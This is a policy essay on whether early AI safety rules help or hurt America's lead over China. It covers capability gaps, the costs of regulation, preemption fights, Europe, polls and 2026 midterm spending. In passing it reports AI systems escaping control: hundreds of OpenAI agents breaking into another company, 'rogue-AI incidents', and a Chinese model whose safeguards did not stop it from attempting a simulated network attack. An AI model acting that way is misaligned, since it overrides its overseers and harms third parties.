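Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. But Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. The average gap in the index was 8 points, which is about seven months of progress, since Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising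 by 14 points a year.

The gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the US. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. Epoch warns that it may have underestimated the open-closed gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

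Private tests can greatly change how far behind a model appears to be. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, included some when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put the Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says many labs buy training data for the tests where they lag, which can raise a model's scores without making it as broadly capable as its rivals.

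The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower gap in cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network. The simulation had no active defenders, so it doesn't show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also says the results can't support conclusions about other capabilities or predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that American models made in April 2026.

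A later Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The two institutes did not estimate how many months this gap represents.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the US-China performance gap at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), but a small percentage can represent many months of work if progress on a test is slow. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

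Trump adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented American chips and finding it harder to copy American models through distillation. Seven months is therefore a reasonable working figure. It says nothing about computing power, in which the United States has an advantage of about nine to one, according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

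### When early regulation pays for itself

The case for early regulation depends on whether it saves more time than it costs. It pays for itself if

c < p₀L₀ − p₁L₁

Here c is the delay early rules themselves cause. The chance of a disaster is p₀ without the rules and p₁ with them, and L₀ and L₁ are the delays that would follow one in each case.

Suppose, for illustration, that early rules slow American AI by one month. Without the rules, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that delays American AI by 24 months, which is an expected delay of 2.4 months. With them, the chance falls to 7 percent and the delay to 12 months, for an expected delay of 0.84 months. The rules therefore reduce the expected delay from a disaster by 1.56 months, which is 0.56 months more than the delay they cause.

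That margin is small, and several plausible changes to the assumptions reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Expected loss without rules (months) | Expected loss with rules (months) | Benefit (months) | Benefit minus cost (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.40 | 0.84 | 1.56 | +0.56 |
| Rules cost two months | 2.40 | 0.84 | 1.56 | −0.44 |
| Disaster half as likely (5% without rules, 3.5% with them) | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
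| Delays half as long (12 months without rules, 6 with them) | 1.20 | 0.42 | 0.78 | −0.22 |
| Rules don't shorten the delay (24 months either way) | 2.40 | 1.68 | 0.72 | −0.28 |
| Rules don't make a disaster less likely (10% either way) | 2.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 | +0.20 |

It is doubtful that early rules would halve the delay. Congress tightened drug law after thalidomide even though the existing law had protected most Americans. If early rules did not shorten the delay, they would have to cut the chance of a disaster from 10 percent to below 5.8 percent to justify losing one month.

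A 24-month delay is also much longer than any that AI incidents have caused so far, such as the 25 days of OpenAI's two training pauses. If a disaster caused no more delay than those pauses did, rules that caused a month's delay could never prevent as much delay as they caused.

In the formula, losing 24 months is exactly 24 times as bad as losing one. But a country with a seven-month lead can lose a month and stay ahead, while it might not if it loses two years. Someone who mainly wants America to stay ahead should therefore give extra weight to large losses, which strengthens the case for early rules.

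### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that c is tiny. He estimates that testing under catastrophic-risk laws such as California's and New York's might cost a company $25 million, while training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allows another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

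By his estimate, America has ten times as much computing power as China, which gives it a lead of one to two years. Rules that added 2 percent to training costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. If equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, the lead would shrink by only about three to six days. Even a 10 percent increase in costs would shorten it by only two weeks to a month.

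Alexander's figure covers only rules for developers. He is much more worried about laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which required schools, hospitals and businesses to assess AI systems for discrimination. Such laws could discourage people from using AI at all, and more chips wouldn't compensate for that.

Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion by looking only at testing. She estimates that a good set of pre-release tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of the cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent of the cost of training GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) puts the cost below 0.5 percent, but it isn't independent support because Wilson worked for the Center.

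Her estimate leaves out what happens when a model fails the tests. Wilson suggests that Congress could forbid the release of a dangerous model until its developer has reduced the risk. Reducing the risk could take weeks or months, and that delay could matter far more than the price of the tests.

Rohit Krishnan makes a broader version of this objection in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but argues that compliance slows down everyone in a company, including people who don't work on it. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He thinks the department slows the business by much more than 2.5 percent. He also worries that compliance work would put off talented young researchers and that rules tend to expand once they exist.

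Krishnan is right that a share of the training budget is a poor measure of delay, but he doesn't estimate the delay himself. Rules would have to slow American developers by about 8 percent for a year to set them back a month. His examples of expanding rules also partly support early regulation, because some of them, such as financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and aviation security after the September 11 attacks, followed disasters.

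### Which threat is greater

The break-even rule doesn't include Chinese progress, so deciding which threat is greater requires separately comparing p₀L₀, the expected loss from a domestic disaster, with the expected loss from Chinese progress over the same period.

In the example, the expected loss from a disaster, p₀L₀, is 2.4 months. If Chinese progress could erase a seven-month lead, the expected loss from it would be the same at a probability of about 34 percent. That loss would be 1.4 months at a probability of 20 percent, making the disaster the greater threat, and 3.5 months at 50 percent, making China the greater threat.

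The United States could also lose a larger future lead. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation, and America leads by 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder. In the other, which Anthropic calls an "authoritarian triumph", China benefits from American computing power. If that scenario erased the whole 12 to 24 months, a probability of only 10 to 20 percent would make its expected loss equal to that of a domestic disaster. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in stricter controls.

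Some evidence suggests that China is unlikely to catch up soon. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many Americans mistake China's ambitions and resources for AI capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into comparable computing capacity. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

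But American policy could quickly make China a stronger competitor. Alexander cites calculations by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling China advanced chips could reduce America's advantage in computing power to about two to one. If the advantage fell to that level from ten to one, America's lead would shrink by between 8 and 17 months, according to Alexander's own conversion of computing power into time.

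Nobody has a reliable probability for either threat, and which one ranks higher depends on which plausible guesses are used. The evidence therefore doesn't support calling a domestic disaster the "greatest" threat, although the two expected losses could well be similar in size.

The comparison also overstates how much a disaster would shrink the American lead, because it counts each month of American delay as a month of lost lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers, so the gap might barely change if American companies held back new models for six months. Restrictions on computing power would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it.

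This protection would weaken during a long halt. If American models did not improve for two years, Chinese developers could catch up and would then have to make further progress on their own. They would probably be slower without a leader to follow, but they could still move ahead.

### When fear crosses borders

A disaster in the United States might also frighten other countries, as Chernobyl did. If the disaster slowed American and Chinese AI equally, the American lead would remain intact. For someone who cares only about that lead, early rules would then have a drawback and no benefit.

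Even a partial reaction in China could change the result. Suppose that, in the original example, each American delay after a disaster led to a Chinese delay half as long. A disaster would then shorten America's lead by 12 months without early rules and by 6 months with them. The benefit of early rules would fall from 1.56 months to 0.78, less than the one month by which the rules themselves shorten the lead.

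Some signs suggest that concern about AI already crosses borders. The Korea Times reports that Chinese officials have warned of AI-driven threats to security and governance. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, saw the rogue-AI incidents of 2026 as an opportunity for the US and Chinese governments to discuss slowing development. But talks would not themselves restrict development, and Chinese leaders might use an American disaster to catch up.

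A disaster in China could also damage American AI if American voters concluded that the technology itself was dangerous. American safety rules would do little to prevent such a disaster, since they don't control how Chinese companies test their models or how Chinese hospitals use them. Planning for incidents could still help American officials explain whether American systems had the same fault. The effect on the US lead would depend on which country restricted AI more.

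Chinese models could also cause harm inside the United States. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, it can't recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. American rules that applied only to American developers would therefore leave part of p₀ unchanged.

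## The reply that regulation is the real threat

Under early regulation, the United States would accept a small delay now to avoid a possible large one later. Accelerationists reject this trade-off. They expect the small delay to grow, and they think people who warn of disaster are helping to turn the public against AI.

### The case for building fast

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023) makes the fullest case in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he calls Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. He wrote it almost two years before Egan and Salvador's article, so he isn't answering them directly. He thinks that AI can improve nearly everything people care about, and that delaying it therefore does great harm. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, he says that slowing AI will cause deaths, which he calls a form of murder.

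He also expects the Chinese government to spread its AI around the world through 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok, so he thinks American companies, large and small, should build as fast as they can. He argues that most of the bad things people might do with AI are already illegal, and that the authorities can use AI to catch offenders.

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, set out the policy theory in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that governments should deal with specific harms as they appear, because planning for the worst case also prevents the best outcomes.

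Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute goes further in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest. He says a well-financed safety lobby has already slowed AI's development and spread, giving America's adversaries a chance to overtake the country. But he offers little evidence of a slowdown. He wrote soon after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, whose main requirement for developers was to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

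Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, while Amodei and other executives were calling for a slowdown. On September 13 he accused unnamed "negative forces" of raising dangers that won't happen, and said winning would help address the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Six days later he called fears about AI a hoax and said the existing criminal and civil justice system could deal with bad uses (ABC News, 2026, *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'*). On September 29 he promised never to "stifle" AI and predicted a race with a winner, a loser and probably no second place (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*).

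His adviser David Sacks had a sharper reply, that the executives could simply agree not to build superintelligence. But a company that stops alone falls behind, and not everyone in the industry wants to stop. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "we should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", according to Tom's Hardware's *President Trump has announced plans for new 'AI Force' and 'AI Czar'*. An agreement among competitors to slow down could also break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

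### Whether rules protect large companies

Andreessen borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they profited. Andreessen thinks AI's Baptists are sincere safety campaigners, and its bootleggers are executives who would make more money if rules created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

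The best evidence for this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

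The GDPR covers companies of almost every size, while American frontier AI laws mostly exempt small ones. The main safety duties in California and New York don't apply to a start-up that trains a modest model. This answers much, but not all, of Andreessen's objection. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed computing threshold will eventually cover smaller companies. Start-ups that build on other companies' models could also suffer if the rules led developers to release fewer models.

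Large companies have not behaved much like bootleggers either. The historian Niall Ferguson reports that Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes AI rules, raised more than $125 million in a year. Its backers include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm. Meta has launched two committees of its own, according to the publication Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks. Anthropic fits the theory better, because it supports some regulation and could easily afford to comply.

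McBride's complaint that the rules address speculative harms is weaker now than it was in the months after Biden's order, when he could say there was little evidence for the fears. Since then, hundreds of OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. The break-in shows that developers can lose control of their systems, though it doesn't show that AI threatens human survival, which was the main claim he disputed.

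The rules most likely to block useful products respond to everyday harm rather than catastrophe. Illinois's ban on AI therapy, for example, may deprive some people of help they can't get elsewhere. The frontier laws, which address catastrophe, mainly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents.

### The cost of differing state laws

Sacks says that 50 different sets of state rules could stifle innovation and endanger the American lead, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

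About $561 billion of this estimate is extra tax revenue that the CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, so the total doesn't measure compliance costs. The figure also depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. A more relevant estimate comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with funding from technology companies, which calculated in 2022 that 50 different state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. But that assumed every state would pass one, and fewer than half had done so by 2025. There seems to be no independent study of what the state AI laws cost.

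The number of AI laws is a poor measure of the burden they impose. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but this count gives a rule on faked campaign videos the same weight as one on testing models. Laws that differ only in strictness are also fairly easy to comply with together. For example, a developer that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

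Requirements that really conflict cost more. At a December 1 debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He said such inconsistencies hurt small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. The example is a good one, but it concerns child safety, which Trump's proposals largely leave to the states.

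### Attempts to override the states

Preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, has failed repeatedly in Congress. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws, but opposition was weaker than the vote suggests. The moratorium could not pass once Marsha Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, and even Ted Cruz then voted to remove it.

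Later attempts have relied mostly on the president and federal agencies (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the yearly defence law | Supporters failed to get it in |
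| December 11, 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | States kept passing laws |
| March 20, 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development | Congress has not enacted it |
| July 1, 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says the agency lacks this power |
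| July 23, 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a House bill barring new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | One of its two authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive |

An executive order can't cancel a state law, but federal pressure can still work. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a Republican bill on frontier models was "unfixable", and the bill died even though a House committee had passed it without dissent. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado's replacement of its law is also a counterexample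 to the fear that early rules never go away.

Thierer himself told Roll Call (*What to watch from Trump's national AI standard*, 2026) that the main objection to the moratorium was "you can't preempt something with nothing". Some Republican state legislators agree. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told NPR (*Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*, 2026) that she would like a strong federal law but wants states to keep their powers until there is one. Proponents of the domestic-disaster argument could also accept a single national standard, provided it kept incident reporting and gave officials narrow emergency powers.

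The White House framework would also leave the most damaging local restrictions in place. It says Congress should not interfere with local decisions about where to put data centers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The framework would therefore preserve Ohio's bans but override reporting rules that cost developers far less.

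### What Europe shows

Accelerationists like to cite Europe as a warning about regulation. Ferguson says the EU has really only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose most advanced model ranked 114th on a leaderboard in mid-2026.

The EU's AI Act can't explain most of Europe's lag in AI, because Europe was already far behind when the law's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Stanford's 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. Investors could have reacted earlier to the 2021 proposal for the law, or to the GDPR, but other causes of the lag are larger and older.

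Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, reported to the European Commission in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that funds in the EU raised only 5 percent of the world's venture capital, compared with 52 percent in the United States and 40 percent in China. He also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Chips account for far more of the cost of training a model than electricity does, so lack of capital probably holds Europe back more, though high power prices do discourage companies from building large data centers.

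The European market is also smaller than its population suggests. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that barriers between EU countries acted like a tariff of about 110 percent on services. Some of those barriers are differences in language and habits, but many are differences in national law. Draghi counted more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. This fragmentation is a much better argument for a single American rulebook than for having no rules.

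The EU's AI Act does not apply to companies in Britain that serve only the British market, yet Britain has no independent company at the frontier. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's best-known laboratory, in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect. China largely caught up with America under heavier AI rules than Europe's.

Regulation has clearly delayed some products in Europe, though. Meta brought its AI assistant to the EU in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch, following a dispute with Ireland's privacy regulator over training data. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been worthless or invasive, but a fall of that size probably deprived users of some useful ones.

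Despite these delays, Microsoft's estimates for the second half of 2025 put Ireland, France and Spain well above the United States in the share of working-age people using generative AI. Europe's rules may have hurt its AI developers more than they slowed adoption, and much of the AI Europeans use is American.

Egan and Salvador don't defend the European model either, since they fear that a disaster would make it look like the safer choice.

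### Whether warnings cause the backlash

In his September 19 post, Trump said critics had attacked data centers and turned to AI itself when that "largely failed", according to The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Announces 'AI Force'*. Six weeks later, voters supported new limits on data centers nearly everywhere the limits were on the ballot. The opposition also began well before that September's warnings. Ferguson cites a count of at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opponents blocked or delayed in 2025.

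Even the Washington Times opinion piece that called the anti-AI mood a gift to China attributes that mood mainly to fears about lost jobs and the cost of infrastructure to households. Neither fear requires a belief in AI disasters, and few respondents in the August 2026 survey gave distrust of AI as their reason for opposing a data center.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines warning of catastrophe made people more concerned about it, but respondents were much more worried about immediate harms whichever headlines they read. The experiments measured concern straight after reading, so they can't show whether months of such news would change votes.

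Polls over time can't settle it either. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, then stayed about level. Between those two dates, prominent researchers called for a pause and warned of extinction, but millions of people were also trying ChatGPT for the first time.

Some warnings about AI are also warnings about jobs. Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and a worker who believed him would have a reason to oppose AI even without thinking it could kill anyone. Accelerationists are probably right that executives damage their own industry when they make such predictions and then keep building AI.

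Keeping quiet about AI's risks also has drawbacks. Amodei told CBS News that the "industry lied to people about the fact that this technology had risks" (*Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). The eight states that sued OpenAI in October accuse it of overstating safety. If a company had hidden a danger before an AI disaster, the public would have good reason to distrust its competitors as well.

### The restriction both sides fear

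Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists nine constraints on the AI race in his June 2026 working paper. They include the supply of advanced chips, electricity, skilled workers and up to $9 trillion of investment over five years, and the ninth is growing public backlash. He says regulation is not one of the constraints in the United States, which fits the domestic-disaster argument better than the accelerationist one.

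The list reflects his judgement, and he does not measure how much each constraint matters. Backlash works largely through regulation, such as bans on construction, so the two are hard to separate. The list also predates the Fable 5 directive.

Both sides want to avoid heavy restriction, and many accelerationists accept some rules. Superville and Tang report that House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, asked in September for "some guardrails" that would let America keep its edge over China. Schruers and his opponents at the December debate agreed that AI needs more oversight.

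They still disagree about what would lead to heavy restrictions. Accelerationists expect them to grow out of early rules and frightening predictions. Three states did pass frontier laws without an AI disaster, which gives this view some support, but those laws are light. The chatbot laws followed deaths, and the data center bans followed complaints about local costs. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thinks major American safety legislation is unlikely before a major incident. If so, blocking early rules would not spare AI companies from regulation after a disaster, and Congress would write that regulation with less experience of what works.

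## How competitiveness-minded audiences have received the argument

Egan and Salvador wrote for readers who put beating China first, such as security officials, investors and members of Congress who give little weight to warnings of catastrophe. There is good evidence that these readers repeat the argument, though most repeat only half of it. There is no good evidence that it has changed their minds about safeguards or that they have acted on it in office.

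### Who says backlash endangers American AI

Many people outside the AI safety movement now say that public hostility to AI could cause the United States to lose its lead. They include the historian Niall Ferguson and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations.

Business leaders also worry about public opposition to AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that AI would lose the public's permission to use so much scarce energy unless it improved things like health and education. This is close to Egan and Salvador's idea of a social license. Kevin O'Leary, an investor planning a 9-gigawatt data center in Utah despite strong local opposition, told CNN that Americans who want China to lead should "just stop building data centers", according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*.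 After the November ballot measures, Semafor expected the results to rattle investors already nervous about AI spending, as quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

The free-market Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* calls the momentum against data centers concerning and cites Google's $15 billion expansion in Malaysia as one consequence. That expansion may have little to do with American voters, because companies also build data centers abroad to be near foreign customers.

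All of these people accept that opposition at home could hold American AI back. Nadella would respond with more useful products and O'Leary with more construction, while Cato opposes a national ban and would leave the decision to local communities. None of them argues that preventing an AI accident would protect the American lead, which is the point that matters most to safety advocates. CNAS, where Egan works, does argue this, but it has received grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a major funder of AI safety work, so it isn't a clear example of the argument spreading beyond the AI safety movement.

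### The optimism gap as a political argument

Supporters of faster AI development often cite the difference between Chinese and American opinion on AI. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, did so at Davos in January 2026, and warned that pessimism and a flood of state laws could make America lose the AI race through a self-inflicted injury. In June, after leaving that post, he said overregulation could make the country lose its lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

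Sacks therefore agrees with the domestic-disaster argument that America's own politics threaten its position, but he mainly blames the people who warn about AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia's Jensen Huang took a similar view the next month, when he told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race and complained of cynicism in the West.

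Others blame China for Americans' wariness of AI. Transformer reports that Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, says China is using propaganda to try to persuade Americans to stop building data centers. Clear Thinker's newsletter article *America Is Scared of AI. China Isn't* makes a similar accusation but concedes that Americans were already wary before the bots got involved.

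ynet's *החלום הסיני, הסיוט האמריקאי* argues that the gap in optimism depends partly on whether people think anyone is strong enough to restrain the companies. If so, credible rules might make Americans more optimistic, which would be a reason to regulate. The article also notes that close to 80 percent of American workers have service or white-collar jobs, which language models threaten most, while services employ about 46 percent of workers in China.

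Chinese AI policy specialists have also become more worried about job losses, which rose from sixth to second among their concerns between early 2024 and early 2026, according to research by Matt Sheehan cited in the same article. Silencing American critics would not remove that concern in either country.

### Polls that set safety against speed

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, exists to strengthen America in its technological competition with China. It and Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty-eight percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans chose keeping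 the rules.

The question made caution easy to choose. It combined safety with data security, which appeals to people who have never thought about an AI disaster, and omitted the possibility that China would benefit from the delay.

In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, three-quarters of Republicans and the same share of Democrats preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so respondents could have chosen it for national security reasons.

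Support is lower for a pause in AI development. A CNBC survey found that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent wanted them to continue, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

None of these polls tests the domestic-disaster argument, because they measure what people prefer, not whether hearing a particular reason changed their minds. A proper test would randomly assign people to hear the domestic-disaster argument, an ordinary safety warning or nothing, then compare the groups' support for safeguards. It would also need to include many people who put beating China first. They seem to be a small minority of the public, and a national sample contains hardly any of the officials and investors whom Egan and Salvador hoped to persuade.

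The argument may be of little use to candidates, because voters seem less interested in the AI race with China than officials are. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology, said after the midterms that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" in places where Republicans needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). This is one lobbyist's judgement after her party did badly, but it fits the polls.

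### What the campaign groups spent in 2026

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the midterms. Leading the Future, the network backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen's firm, wants light federal rules that would override state laws.

Public First wants stronger safeguards. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the company's donations on elections.

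Published totals differ by tens of millions of dollars. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The largest figures come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated article in NDTV Profit.

| Source | What it counts | Industry side | Pro-regulation side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
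| Gage | Super PACs' direct spending in federal filings, as of November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | $72.3 million |
| UA.News, citing CNBC | Direct spending on federal candidates, to October 20 | About $34 million | $39 million | Stated as $78.5 million, though the parts add up to about $73 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Not given | Not given | $79 million |
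| NDTV Profit | Overall spending by the two main networks, partly by their own count | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | More than $117 million |

Gage's figure for the industry side is probably too low. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to TechCrunch figures in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and about $8 million more in the general election, according to CNBC. Adding that total of about $35 million to Gage's $44.4 million for the other side gives roughly $80 million, which is close to White's total.

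The much larger figures for the two networks probably include money that the federal trackers leave out. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and spending on a governor's race does not appear in federal filings. The networks may also have counted transfers to other committees and their own running costs.

Supporters of regulation spent more over the whole campaign in every count that separates the two sides. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) puts spending by safety groups and individual donors at $48 million by mid-October. But both sides got some of their money from people who work in AI or invest in it, so the contest was not simply between the industry and its critics.

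### Messages and results

Leading the Future used the competitiveness argument against regulation. In January, its leaders warned lawmakers about "demagoguery that would cause us to fall behind", according to HR NEWS (2026). In September, one of them said embracing innovation would let the country keep leading the world in AI, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

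Supporters of regulation succeeded mostly by talking about everyday problems. ynet reports that no Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centers between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign, and another 387 attacked large technology companies. These advertisements gave voters reasons to restrict AI based on local costs and corporate power, without mentioning America's lead.

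Candidates backed by Leading the Future won more often than those backed by Public First, but Leading the Future mainly chose safe seats. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, with two races still undecided, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

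According to Gage, Leading the Future's network lost the three competitive general-election races it chose. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where the network and an allied committee supported Republican Senator Darline Graham. Estimates of their spending range from $3.2 million in federal records to $4.8 million in press reports. The Democrats backed by Public First won in the general election and most of the Republicans it backed lost, but a Democratic wave would have produced much the same result without the group's help.

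The industry network's clearest success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. The network spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of the spending for him range from $13.2 million to $19 million, depending on which groups are counted. It is hard to infer voters' views on AI from the result, because the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and had the support of a $10 million super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg.

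The attack on Bores also hurt the industry's campaign. Many OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Stan reports that in October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. The election gave politicians a reason to distance themselves from the industry, but that doesn't mean they were persuaded that safeguards would protect American leadership.

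### Reasons officials have given for acting

If an official adopted a safeguard and said it was meant to protect the American lead from a disaster or a backlash, that would show the argument had changed policy. California's frontier AI law is a partial example. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, he said it would build public trust, and that regulation could protect communities while the AI industry continued to thrive. Those statements don't refer to a disaster or compare the United States with China.

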